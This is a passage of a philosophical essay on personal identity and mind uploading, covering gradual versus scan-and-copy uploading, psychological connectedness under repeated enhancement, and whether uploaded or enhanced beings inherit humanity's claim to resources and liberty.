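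Premise 2 follows from the logic of identity. If Dave is the same person from each month to the next, he is the same person at the end as at the start. Anyone who denies premise 1 has to say that replacing 1 percent of a brain can end a person's existence. Surgeons could also replace less at a time, even a single neuron, and people lose neurons in everyday life without dying. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake throughout, with an unbroken stream of consciousness. He considers this very strong evidence that the same person is still there.

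He then argues that if Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why Dave would not survive one that takes hours, minutes, or seconds. The limit of this series is instant uploading, which replaces the whole brain at once.

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. So he survives instant uploading.

Wide psychological theorists and closest-continuer theorists can accept all of this. Narrow psychological theorists can accept that Dave survives gradual uploading but deny that he survives instant uploading. Biological theorists who require a living brain deny that he survives either kind. They don't have to identify the month in which he dies, because they can say that he dies gradually.

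Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* discusses this reply in connection with the philosopher Michael Hauskeller and illustrates it with an example. Suppose someone overlays a picture of you, line by line, with a picture of your identical evil twin. Nobody can see any change, yet at some point the picture stops being of you. The example shows that a real change can have no visible boundary. But it begins with two people, whereas Dave's surgeons are not putting in anyone else's neurons, and whether a second person comes into existence during the surgery is the point in dispute.

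The arguments from nondestructive and gradual uploading lead to opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so at least one of them is unsound. Chalmers leans towards optimism and would be happy to upload gradually, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual uploading are what allow a person to survive the move from one system to another. Many people think the ship of Theseus remains the same ship as its owners replace its planks over the years, but that a duplicate built from scratch would be a new one.

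### Whether gradual replacement differs from scanning and copying

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider reject both routes. They object to destructive uploading because a person could be in Australia one moment and in an American computer the next without passing through anywhere in between, and they hold that objects don't move like that. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, answers that some objects do. A university can move from one town to another by decree, and a database can move between computers. His reply works against a claim about all objects. But a university depends on rules and agreements in a way that a dog does not, so someone who thinks people are more like dogs can keep the objection.

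Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading has the same defect, because there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the new mind begins. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment, because a working mind exists throughout, first 99 percent biological and 1 percent silicon, then 98 and 2. Corabi and Schneider also argue that a gradual process could send one stream of consciousness to two places. Chalmers doubts that two separate systems could both be fully integrated with the same remaining brain. If a case did end with two independent minds, it would be another kind of fission, which is a puzzle even without uploading.

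Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that a person survives both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or survives neither. They assume that both procedures produce exactly the same artificial brain, built from billions of artificial neurons. They then connect the two through instant replacement, in which a device sits beside each neuron and a single switch makes all the devices take over the neurons' work at once.

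Wiley and Koene first compare instant replacement with scan-and-copy, which differ in distance. Scan-and-copy builds the new brain across the room or farther away, but even instant replacement moves each neuron's function tens of microns, to the device beside it. If a person survives a jump of microns but not one of meters, then either there is an exact distance at which people start to die, or people survive less and less as the distance grows. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd and conclude that distance is irrelevant.

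Wiley and Koene make the same argument about speed as about distance. Replacing a brain's neurons over 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 every second, and doing it in one day would mean replacing a million every second. It seems arbitrary to say that a person survives at one speed and dies at a slightly higher one. If neither distance nor speed matters, gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must have the same result. Wiley and Koene believe that the person survives both, but their argument is equally consistent with her surviving neither.

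This looks like the paradox of the heap again. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, but the two sides disagree about whether gradual replacement differs from scan-and-copy, so they think it is simpler to assume there is no difference.

Weber disputes the step about speed. A tree survives losing its leaves and growing new ones. But if something destroyed all its cells and instantly replaced them, the result would be a new tree, however similar. Likewise, a car remains the same car if a garage replaces its parts over the years, but not if the garage scraps every part overnight and assembles the same model from new ones. So speed can matter, at least for ordinary things.

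Weber's explanation is that a lasting object has to be largely responsible for its own later states, which he calls immanent causation. A new part takes time to become a working part of the old object. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and each new part needs three units of time to be incorporated. If someone replaces one part per unit of time, after ten units 97 parts are old or incorporated, and these mostly determine what the object does next. Replacing five parts per unit leaves 85 such parts, and replacing ten leaves 70.

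If a complete replacement takes time *T* and each new part needs time *k* to be incorporated, then once the process is well under way, the incorporated share of the brain is 1 − *k*/*T*. Suppose that an artificial neuron needs a day to become part of Ruth's brain. The incorporated share at any moment would be 99 percent in a 100-day procedure and half in a two-day procedure. In a procedure of a day or less, it would fall to zero.

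In scan-and-copy, no old parts remain to incorporate the new ones. Weber concludes that the same piece of mental hardware lasts through gradual uploading, while scan-and-copy destroys that piece and creates another. He also criticizes Wiley and Koene for assuming that survival depends only on what the earlier and later beings are like. If a being came to match Ruth by chance, with no causal connection to her, it would not be Ruth.

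Weber shows that one can consistently trust gradual uploading and distrust scan-and-copy. It is less clear how much this protects the patient, because nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become part of a brain. If taking part in the brain's activity for a tenth of a second were enough, a one-minute upload would count as gradual. Weber also accepts that there may be borderline speeds at which there is no fact about whether the person survives, which is harder to accept about oneself than about a car.

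Some people distrust scan-and-copy because it interrupts the stream of consciousness. Wiley (2019) replies that this objection does not fit how people treat one another in real medical cases. People regard a patient who wakes from general anesthesia, for example, as the same person. But the patient has kept her brain, so the narrow psychological view also implies that she is the same person.

### Whether people persist like trees or like plays

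Weber's reply assumes that people persist as other material things do. Olson thinks this is the main obstacle to uploading, more basic than the puzzles about copies. A material thing can replace all its matter gradually, as living bodies do, but not all at once. Nobody could send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message, and if people are animals or brains, nobody can send them as information either.

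Many enthusiasts reply that a person is a pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Olson objects that patterns don't do anything. Like the number seventeen, the pattern of words in *Moby-Dick* never changes, while a person wakes up, thinks and falls asleep. Only a particular thing that has the pattern can do that, so the question is whether that thing survives uploading.

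*Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) offers a more careful version, based on the distinction between a type and its tokens. The word "the" is one type, and a page may contain twenty tokens of it. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* was a token that disappeared long ago, but the play is a type that survives in every copy. Walker thinks personal identity has both a type aspect and a token aspect. On his view, destructive uploading destroys the token but preserves the type, and if a clinic makes a thousand uploads, all are tokens of the same person.

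Walker argues that losing the token can be worth it. In one example, aliens warn you that a stroke tonight will destroy many of your memories and dull your mind. They can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of you may live. Most people Walker asked would rather the replica lived. He stipulates that you choose selfishly and would prefer life after the stroke to death, so he takes this preference to show that people expect to survive as the replica. But by his own informal count, most people would refuse to step into a teletransporter. Walker explains this by saying that saving a few weeks on a trip to Mars is too small a reward for losing one's token. The difference between the two responses could also mean that people's reactions to such stories are unreliable.

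In another example, humanity discovers that aliens have long been replacing everyone's body each night to protect people from radiation. Walker points out that nobody would conclude from being only a day old that their children were not theirs or that their driver's license belonged to someone else. People would no doubt carry on as before, but they would need parents and licensed drivers whether or not anyone had survived the night, so their carrying on shows little about whether they survived.

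Walker's theory has more trouble with a case from Olson. In it, the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of the philosopher's brain and wants to question a replica about his work, to spare Wittgenstein himself the ordeal. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein himself back. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan. Walker can say that each society would get a new token of the same type. But the being who endured the questioning would be a token, as was the man who died in 1951. Ruth, lying in the scanner, has experiences to lose, whereas *Hamlet* loses nothing when a manuscript burns because the manuscript has no experiences.

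Wang, in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the physics of consciousness. In his view, experience depends on energy-consuming processes in one particular physical system, so nobody can copy or move it. An upload without consciousness would be worthless as a continuation of the person, and if an upload were conscious, that consciousness would belong to "it" and not to "me".

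Chalmers suspects there may be no deep fact about survival for these theories to describe. If so, concern for one's own future has no special justification even in ordinary life, though he finds it impossible to give up. People who came to care about their future uploads as they now care about themselves next year would not be mistaken. This would remove most of the fear of uploading, but it would also mean that nobody has ever survived in the deep sense that people hope for.

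### If everyone uploaded

On the pessimistic view, if everyone uploaded destructively, everyone would die. Each copy would tell the copies of its original's family that the procedure had worked, and nobody would be left to contradict it. Torres calls this process Going Extinct, and it would be the largest loss of life in history, even if it looked like a popular medical treatment.

Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives who have uploaded gradually, the belief that uploading kills will seem faintly ridiculous. He may be right that people would come to believe they can survive uploading, but they would believe this even if uploading did kill, because the copies would behave the same way.

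If Weber is right, whether a person survives uploading depends on the method, and destructive scanning may well be feasible first. Brain mapping already relies on dead tissue, and Chalmers fears that gradual uploading may not be available in his lifetime. A society could therefore upload everyone by a method that nobody survives, decades before a survivable method existed.

Even on the pessimistic view, universal uploading need not cut many lives short. Someone who uploads on her deathbed loses very little life. If everyone used a nondestructive method, the originals could live out their lives, and only uploads would remain after the last original died naturally. If copying counts as descent, humanity might continue in those uploads as it does in children. But on this view, people who uploaded to go on living would no more survive as their uploads than parents survive as their children, however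 human the uploads seemed.

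## How much psychological change a person can survive

Even if uploading did not kill Ruth, the changes over the next four centuries may have done so gradually. She lost almost all the memories, opinions and habits she had as a schoolteacher, though never many at once. The same could happen to someone who never uploads but keeps enhancing her living brain for long enough.

### Connectedness and continuity

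Philosophers mostly discuss this in Parfit's terms. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, starts with direct psychological relations. These hold between an experience and the later memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, and different expressions of a lasting character trait. A person at one time is psychologically connected to themselves at another when such relations hold between the two. Psychological connectedness comes in degrees, because there can be many of these relations or few.

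Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of psychological relations, such as memory, in which every link is strong enough. Parfit defines it as having no degrees, so the chain is either unbroken or it isn't. In an example from Parfit (1973), someone cannot remember a certain day, so no memory connects them to it. There is still continuity of memory if, on every day since, they remembered the day before.

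In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares the connections in a life to the overlapping strands of a rope. A few connections are not enough to make two people one. In his example, Jane receives copies of some of Paul's memory traces and seems to vividly remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, where she has never been. She is still Jane, even though she now knows what that moment was like for Paul.

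Parfit also requires each link to be strong, meaning that the number of direct connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. Gustafsson (2021), in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, repeats the philosopher Anthony Brueckner's complaint that nothing seems special about half. Gustafsson adds that a cutoff may make sense for identity, which is all or nothing, but makes less sense for what matters in survival, which plausibly comes in degrees.

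### Many small upgrades

Suppose each of Ruth's upgrades keeps 90 percent of the direct links that the previous ones left in place. To keep the arithmetic simple, let an upgrade pass if it keeps at least half the links to the version before it. Every upgrade then passes easily, but after *n* upgrades, the share of her original links that remains is 0.9ⁿ. The table also shows the share that remains if each upgrade keeps 99 percent.

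| Upgrades | Original links left at 90 percent each | Original links left at 99 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 6 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 48% | 93% |
| 22 | 10% | 80% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 230 | practically none | 10% |

If each upgrade preserves 90 percent of Ruth's psychological connections to her original self, fewer than half remain after the seventh. From then on she is no longer strongly connected to that self, though she is still continuous with it. After four centuries of one upgrade a decade, 1.5 percent of the connections remain. Smaller upgrades only delay this. If each preserves 99 percent, she falls below half at the 69th.

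A man who loses 60 percent of his links in a single operation fails the test, although he keeps four times as large a share as Ruth has after 22 upgrades. If survival depends on how much of a person is left, he should have the better claim to have survived. A defender of continuity can answer that Ruth, unlike the man, had time to form new memories and plans between upgrades and to live with each change before choosing the next. The two sides disagree about whether surviving means keeping enough of what you were or changing in the right way.

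*The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), a chapter of a philosophy dissertation, lists eight kinds of psychological feature that can connect a person over time: memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects. Nobody could count these connections in a real mind, and they don't all matter equally. Memories matter little. If a timid man with no interest in politics woke up with Winston Churchill's memories of the war, he would not be Churchill. Ordinary beliefs, such as who is the funniest comedian on television, matter little more than memories. Dispositions such as generosity or suspicion last longer and affect much more of what a person does.

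Psychological features also depend on one another. A suspicious person makes other people guarded, which confirms her suspicions and leads her to find things out by devious means. An upgrade that removed her suspicion might change far more than one trait. Another upgrade might replace half of Ruth's factual beliefs and leave her much as she was. So a clinic could keep 90 percent of someone's psychological links and still destroy most of what she cared about. It could also perform 22 upgrades without changing her love for her daughter.

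### Methuselah

David Lewis, who held that a person about to divide is already two people, also accepted that a very long life could contain more than one person. His example is the biblical Methuselah, who lives for 969 years. Lewis stipulates that Methuselah's psychological connectedness fades as he ages, so that parts of his life more than 137 years apart are too weakly related to belong to one person.

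Lewis thinks of a person as a series of stages, each of which is that person during a short period. A series makes up a person if all its stages are suitably related to one another and no stage outside the series is suitably related to all of them. The second condition excludes fragments. For example, the teaching notes *Lewis* (2001) point out that someone's Tuesday stages alone don't make up a person.

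Methuselah's first 137 years meet both conditions, so they make up a person. The years from age 1 to 138 also meet them, as does every other 137-year stretch up to his death. His life therefore contains a different person for each moment at which such a stretch can begin. At 500, Methuselah shares his body and thoughts with every person whose stretch began between the ages of 363 and 500. His life is long enough for seven of these persons to live one after another without overlapping, with ten years left over.

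Visitors would still see only one old man. *Survival and Identity*, a set of notes on Lewis's paper of the same name, explains that Lewis allows for this by letting us count the people in a room by identity *at a time*. Two persons are identical at a time if they share their stage at that time.

Lewis accepts that many overlapping persons share Methuselah's long life because he wants both identity and psychological relations to be what matters in survival. If connectedness matters and Methuselah at 900 has no psychological connections to the boy he was, calling them the same person would mean that identity can hold without what matters.

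Parfit replies that "a different person" has two meanings. It can mean that Methuselah has changed a great deal, or that someone else has replaced him. The second would require a break in continuity, which Methuselah's life does not contain. Parfit suggests speaking of successive selves within one life. Strong connectedness unites each self, and continuity unites the whole series. He does not think a self is a further kind of object, just as medieval England is not. Speakers can choose where one self ends and the next begins, depending on which changes seem important.

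Parfit also thinks that fading matters in real lives. You are less connected to yourself in old age than to yourself next year, and he thinks it cannot be irrational to care less about a later self when the relation that matters is weaker. This differs from caring less about the future simply because it is far off. Caring less might still be morally wrong, since a person's later selves have no say in what she does now. The schoolteacher could accept that the being alive four centuries from now will be her and still not save much for it.

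Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, answers Parfit's main objection, which concerned fission. Two persons who share a stage share every thought they have then, so neither can wish for its own survival in particular. They can only share a plural wish to survive, which in its weak form is satisfied if at least one of them survives.

The answer has an odd result when applied to Methuselah. Suppose that at 100 he hopes to be alive at 230. The weak wish comes true, because one of the persons present when he makes it lives from age 100 to 237. But if he hopes to be alive at 300, the wish cannot come true, however healthy he is at that age, because none of the persons who made it lives that long. Most people would think a drug that kept Methuselah well until 300 had given him what he wished for.

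In *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*, Campbell (2001) finds Lewis's view highly implausible because it implies that one human body can embody different persons at different times and several at once. Campbell argues that counting by stages does not solve this problem. On the standard psychological theory, a future person with no direct connections to you can still be you and have what matters in survival for you.

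Campbell's case is strong as a claim about identity but harder to accept as a claim about what matters in survival. If doctors offered you a life of 969 years in which all your current affections and plans would be gone by the third century, you might reasonably value the later centuries less than the earlier ones, even if you were sure that you would still be the person living them.

### Agar on memory and identity

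Agar thinks radical enhancement could break a person's psychological connection to their earlier self much faster than old age does. In Danaher's account of the argument for IEET, it applies both to metaphysical identity, which makes you the same person as before, and to evaluative identity, which makes your continued existence worth having from your own point of view.

The argument depends on how people remember their own lives. The brain stores outlines of experiences rather than full recordings, and a person fills in these outlines with her present knowledge, skills and interests each time she remembers. In his last years, Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot that he had been president. Agar speculates that the outlines of those memories may have survived, but that Reagan had lost much of the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

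Radical enhancement would improve a person's knowledge and skills, but it might also leave her with interests so different that her old life no longer seemed worth reconstructing. Danaher's example is his own 120-kilometer bicycle ride, an achievement for him that would be easy for a radically enhanced successor. Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter* who comes from a society with sixteenth-century technology. After she acquires radio senses, great strength and the power to switch off pain, she cares less and less about who she used to be.

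This fits Ruth closely. She has an archive of her childhood, so she has not lost the facts. But on Agar's account, looking something up is not the same as remembering it, and she may have stopped looking because nothing there interests her. Agar's argument is again precautionary, since he claims only that enhancement *might* do this to people.

In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, Danaher (2014) makes several objections to Agar's argument. It does not rule out a gradual change in which each stage keeps a strong link to the one before. Children whose parents had edited their genes would be born posthuman and would have no earlier self to lose. Agar also compares enhancement with a contented human adulthood, but for many people the alternative will be death. If enhancement offers even a small chance of survival and refusing it offers none, the risk to identity is worth taking.

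Agar accepts the last point. He agrees that someone whose car is speeding towards a cliff should throw herself out, even though she may die. But he thinks people would do better to survive as moderately enhanced versions of themselves if they can. He also says this particular argument gives no reason to reject radical life extension.

That concession is hard to reconcile with Methuselah. If the danger is that a later self will not care about the earlier one, a very long life could create that danger without enhancement. Agar can reply that a long-lived human would at least keep human interests, and so could still understand what a bicycle ride had meant to her. But she could understand an old interest without sharing it, and many people of 60 find it hard to care about their diaries from the age of 16.

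### Whether moderate steps protect the person

Agar accepts moderate enhancement and Danaher suggests gradual change, but someone who reaches radical enhancement through moderate steps can still lose most of her connectedness to her earlier self. In the example where each step preserves 90 percent of Ruth's psychological links, no single step seems drastic, yet after 22 steps she has about a tenth of her original links. If Agar is right to fear that radical enhancement would make her lose touch with her past, the gradual route would not prevent it.

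Brennan's weak transhumanism avoids this result by spreading the steps over generations, which limits how much any one person changes in total. On the invented figures, Ruth might be allowed one upgrade, or perhaps two or three. Her grandchildren would start from a higher baseline and take another. After 22 generations, people could have the abilities that Ruth reached in 22 upgrades, and no one along the way would have lost more than a small part of themselves.

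Brennan does not count changes made before the age of two, because he thinks little is at risk that early. On average, people remember nothing from before their third birthday, and a toddler has only a rudimentary sense of self and no settled values that enhancement could overturn.

Moderate steps can lead to a radical endpoint while preserving everyone's identity, but no single person undergoes the whole change. That makes the plan of little use to Ruth, who wanted to see the far future herself. Brennan admits that most transhumanists will be disappointed. He makes one exception, for people who have fallen behind an enhanced society and want to catch up all at once. He compares their decision to voluntary euthanasia and would allow them to "psychologically euthanise" themselves after a full assessment and proper consent.

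Brennan's rule limits gains in ability, which only roughly track the loss of psychological connections. An implant that gave someone a savant's arithmetic could be a radical enhancement without changing her character, whereas a modest adjustment to her moods could make her a stranger to her family. Some patients already report feeling unlike themselves after deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and they wonder whether a new trait belongs to them or to the device. Brennan replies that these patients wanted relief from symptoms and did not expect their personalities to change, while people who sought enhancement would be better prepared. But even if preparation might make the change less distressing, their personalities would change just as much.

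### Schneider on merging with AI

Schneider thinks people who want to become superintelligent should first find out what they are. A thing's essential properties are those it cannot lose without ceasing to exist. An espresso machine, for example, ceases to exist if it melts, but not if someone switches it off. If an enhancement removes one of your essential properties, the person with the sharper mind and fitter body will be someone else, so knowingly choosing it would be "tantamount to suicide".

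She mainly argues against patternism, Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. In cognitive science terms, the pattern includes a person's memories, senses, attention and way of reasoning. Patternism makes uploading look safe, because a computer might reproduce the whole pattern. But enhancement deliberately changes the pattern. New senses, a larger working memory and faster reasoning all alter features that, according to patternism, make a person who they are.

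A patternist can reply that the pattern may change as long as it changes gradually. Ruth then survives all her upgrades, but patternism becomes a theory of continuity and loses what made it attractive, the idea that something recognizable about a person stays the same while the material changes. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks, which persists as the water is replaced, but Ruth's upgrades change the pattern itself.

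*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes an imagined clinic in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. Its most ambitious product, Merge, enhances a customer's mental functions and moves them all to the cloud over five years. If you are essentially your brain, Merge kills you, since it replaces the brain. If you are a soul, you would need a reason to think your soul would stay with the enhanced mind. If you are a psychological chain, Merge is safe only if it does not change your memories and personality too sharply. If Merge worked in monthly steps that each kept 90 percent of the remaining psychological links, a customer would pass the simplified test every month but have only about 0.2 percent of her original links after five years.

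Turner and Schneider do not claim to know which theory is right. They recommend "metaphysical humility" and provisionally advise people to prefer biological enhancements to those that replace the brain's material. They accept that chips might preserve psychological continuity, but chips raise doubts about copies, consciousness and authenticity that milder methods avoid.

Keeping the brain is a sensible way to hedge between theories of personal identity, because it protects a customer if she *is* her brain. It does less to limit psychological change, because a drug or an edited gene could alter someone's character, including the schoolteacher's affections, as thoroughly as a chip could.

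Turner and Schneider are more optimistic about tools outside the head. They think lifelogs, detailed records of a person's daily life, can strengthen psychological continuity. They are less sure that lifelogs help under narrative theories of identity, which stress the story that ties a life together. Ruth's archive is a lifelog, and their doubt seems right in her case because the archive can remind her of a fact she has forgotten but cannot make it matter to her again.

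### The dilemma for transhumanists

Transhumanists usually say that people should want to become posthuman because they will live longer and better, and that they can become posthuman because a person is a pattern that technology could preserve. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) argues that these two claims depend on opposite views of personal identity.

Suppose a surgeon is about to replace half your brain with powerful silicon circuits. You know that someone will wake up with the other half and many of your traits, but will that person be you? On the reductive view, which Parfit defends, the question may have no definite answer, though most people feel that it must. It would then be like asking whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. Once we know what changed and what stayed the same, the answer depends on how much continuity we choose to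 require.

Weir follows Parfit in concluding that, if this is what identity amounts to, identity does not matter. Ruth dies at the seventh upgrade if survival requires half her original links, but at the eighth if it requires 45 percent. Lewis conceded that such a cutoff is more or less arbitrary, and nobody should dread an upgrade because of an arbitrary number. But if identity does not matter, the promise that *you* will be there to enjoy the posthuman future loses much of its appeal.

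Transhumanists could instead hold that identity is a deep further fact, which would require something like an indivisible soul. Survival would then matter as much as people usually think. But they would need a new reason to think the soul would move into a computer along with the pattern.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa disputes the first half of the dilemma. He argues that someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces should start valuing such solids, and need not stop loving cubes. In the same way, people who learn that identity is continuity should start valuing continuity. Weir replies that if you valued amethyst because you believed it prevented drunkenness, and then learned that it was ordinary quartz colored violet, you would have good reason to value it less.

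Which analogy fits depends on what a person wanted from survival. Someone who hoped that a deep fact would carry her into the future is like the owner of the amethyst, but someone who wanted to finish her book and see her daughter grow old loses nothing when she learns that survival consists in psychological connections. So a transhumanist can accept the reductive view and still have something to look forward to, as Parfit did. Weir therefore goes too far in calling the usual case for transhumanism incoherent.

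Weir also argues that people who care about these connections have reason to choose enhancements that keep them strong, and therefore ones that are conservative about human nature. This point is harder to answer. Like Davies's conservative bias, it gives the schoolteacher more reason to want a faithful upload than to want what Ruth became. She might want a being like the later Ruth to exist for its own sake, but that is different from wanting to live on.

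### Whether psychology alone is enough

All these arguments about degrees of change assume that psychological relations are what matters in survival. Gustafsson argues that these relations can be what matters only if a continuing brain produces them.

The argument begins with an old puzzle about an officer who captures a flag and remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, he still remembers the flogging but has forgotten the flag and everything after it. If only memories connect the stages of a life, and the chain of memories has to run forwards in time, nothing links the officer to the general. The officer would then have no special reason to care what happens to the general, although they are stages of one ordinary life.

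Parfit describes a more familiar version. Some sleeping pills leave a person awake for an hour and erase her memory of the last half of it. During that half hour, she has no memory link to the person who will wake up in her bed. If forward chains of memory were all that mattered, she should be as alarmed as if she had taken a deadly poison.

One repair is to let the chain run in both directions, so that the officer is linked back to the boy, and the boy forward to the general. But in the case of the divided brain, this would also wrongly link Lefty to Righty, by going back to Ruth and then forward. Lefty would then have the same kind of self-interested reason to care about Righty's old age as about his own, which is implausible.

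Another repair counts beliefs and desires as connections too. The officer and the general share many of these, so the forward chain holds. But suppose Lefty publishes a philosophy paper that persuades Righty of most of Lefty's basic beliefs. Righty's beliefs now depend on Lefty's, and enough of this influence would again give Lefty a special concern for Righty. Gustafsson concludes that only connections with their normal cause should count, and the normal cause includes the brain's continuous existence. Uploading breaks that continuity, so it may fail to preserve what matters even if the upload is conscious.

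The objection about the paper shows that some causes have to be excluded, since otherwise every successful teacher would partly survive in her students. It is less clear that a continuing brain is the only cause that should count. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* describes Sarah, who plans to read all of Aristotle and gives up. An Aristotle fanatic hears of it, locks her up and makes her read the books on pain of death. Her old plan helped cause her reading but did not motivate it, so the two are not connected in the relevant way. The chapter accepts unusual causes, such as a teletransporter, if they support the normal working of the mind. A rule like this might include a faithful upload, which acts on the schoolteacher's own plans, and exclude Righty, who merely found an argument convincing. Its defenders would still have to say exactly where to draw the line between copying a belief and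 persuading someone of it.

Gustafsson himself thinks that continuity of experience is what matters. If he is right, the share of links Ruth keeps is irrelevant. She could lose every memory and trait and still have reason to care about her future, provided her stream of experience was unbroken.

### Enhancement and growing up

Everyone has already been through a change about as large as the ones Agar fears. An adult has hardly any direct psychological links to the infant she was. She remembers nothing from that time, has carried out none of the infant's intentions and shares few of its interests, yet nobody says that the infant died.

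Memory fails here for a reason similar to the one Agar gives. *Memories of Memories*, a section of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, suggests that people forget infancy because they outgrow it, not simply because the memories decay. To remember an early experience, you would have to retrieve the record and reconstruct how your earlier mind reacted to it. An adult can no longer do that, and Ruth can't do it either after four centuries.

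The comparison is good evidence against Lewis's claim that identity requires connectedness, but several explanations fit it. Perhaps an adult is the same person she was as an infant because a continuous psychological chain joins the two, in which case Ruth survives too. Or perhaps she is the same person because she is the same living organism. That would support the survival of someone who enhanced her body and brain gradually, but not of someone who was uploaded. We can't tell from childhood which explanation is right, because ordinary children have both kinds of continuity.

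An infant's growth into an adult is weak evidence about how much an adult would lose through an equally large change. An infant has no marriage, unfinished novel or convictions, so it loses very little that it had reason to protect when it outgrows its interests. An adult who changed as much could lose a great deal, even if she survived.

Agar uses this difference to distinguish childhood from adulthood. In the passages that Danaher quotes, Agar defines adulthood as the stage at which someone has the resources to make final and decisive plans, with no higher authority over her basic values. Childhood prepares for that stage, so a good parent will not let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however well the child argues for it. Agar holds that people who expect radical enhancement are in the child's position. If he is right, they cannot fully commit to anything. And if each later self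 also expects to be enhanced, they remain children for as long as they keep improving and may never become adults.

Danaher objects that this comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which no further change is desirable, which assumes what Agar needs to prove. He also doubts that any one stage of a life has authority over the others. Agar replies that the authority comes from an adult's rational capacities, which she has even when she decides badly. But if rational capacities give authority, greater ones might give more, so Agar needs to explain why the present human level is enough.

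The idea of perpetual childhood is still partly right. Ruth made each change because she wanted it at the time, and she could expect her later self to think little of her reasons. But people already live with a milder form of this. A student who begins a long training knows it will change her tastes and opinions, and she can still commit to it.

The student's change is welcome partly because of its direction. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* argues that concern for one's future need not shrink in proportion to lost connections, because some losses bring a person closer to her ideal self. A coward about to become brave will lose a trait that ran through everything he did, but he has good reason to look forward to the change. By this standard, the amount of change matters less than whether the person, before changing, would see the result as an improvement by her own values.

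This could justify the schoolteacher's early upgrades, since she wanted her memory repaired and may always have wished to think faster and lose her temper less often. It is much less likely to justify the last ones. By the 22nd upgrade in the invented example, the choice was guided by the ideals of someone who had a tenth of the schoolteacher's links and was moving towards ideals that the schoolteacher had never held and perhaps could not have understood.

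## How much continuity a human claim requires

By her fourth century as an upload, Ruth remembers almost nothing of the schoolteacher's life, though an unbroken chain of changes connects the two of them. Whether that connection gives her a share in humanity's claim depends on who holds the claim. It could belong to each living person, to humanity as a group that outlasts its members, or to whoever inherits it from the people who had it first. The holder matters because a person, a group and an inheritance each continue through time in a different way.

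### A person, a group and an inheritance

If the claim belongs to each living person, it protects that person's own future. The schoolteacher had a claim to go on living and developing. Ruth can rely on that claim only if she is the schoolteacher or has whatever relation to her matters in survival, so the disputes about scanning and psychological connectedness affect whether she can. If the scan killed the schoolteacher, her claim ended with her. Ruth may still have a personal claim, but it began when she woke up in the computer.

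A group's claim doesn't depend on any particular member. Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, and that the key difference from extinction seems to be whether others survive them. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters to us more than our own. We go on caring about other things even though we know we will die, but we would find that much harder if we knew the human race would soon disappear. If Scheffler is right, a person could lose her own place in the future while humanity's survival, which she cared about more, remained possible.

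An entitlement that passes to heirs requires no psychological link between them and the original holder. A niece can inherit a house from an uncle she never met, and an adopted child or a charity can inherit too. Heirs need only show that they qualify under the rules of inheritance. People could likewise leave their share of the world's resources to an AI, which would be their heir without being human. But a person cannot bequeath her vote, and the freedom to enhance oneself seems more like a vote than like money. The inheritance model therefore fits humanity's claim to resources better than its claim to liberty.

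Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, very tentatively suggest some minimum shares for humans in a world with digital minds. Everybody should have access to a fantastically good life, with the option of becoming posthuman. Present humanity should control a significant part of all accessible natural resources and wealth, perhaps 10 percent. Past generations might receive more than 1 percent of humanity's allocation, because someone could still carry out dead people's wishes or build replicas of them. The good life is promised to individuals, but the 10 percent is assigned to humanity as a group, so it needs a further rule about who counts as humanity once the first owners have changed, copied themselves or died.

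### Newborns and the last upload

A newborn has none of her grandparents' memories, beliefs or plans, and she is not psychologically continuous with anyone who lived before her. Yet humanity has always continued through newborns, so a group can continue without psychological continuity between its old and new members.

Psychological continuity isn't enough for a group either. Suppose everyone dies except one upload, who lives for a million years with an unbroken chain of memory and character. Her personal claim is intact, but she is one person, and in Finneron-Burns's comparison, one surviving tree is not a forest. Even if humanity survives in her, as a family survives in its last member, it has stopped renewing itself. She could start a new population by making or raising other people, but not merely by remaining herself.

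A defender of psychological continuity can answer that a newborn doesn't stay disconnected for long. Within a few years she speaks her parents' language, shares many of their beliefs and takes part in plans they made before she was born. Each generation overlaps with the next and teaches it. Nobody alive knows the name of anyone who lived 10,000 years ago, but a chain of teaching leads back to those people, much as a chain of memory leads back to days an old woman has forgotten. On this view humanity needs psychological continuity, and teaching between people provides it.

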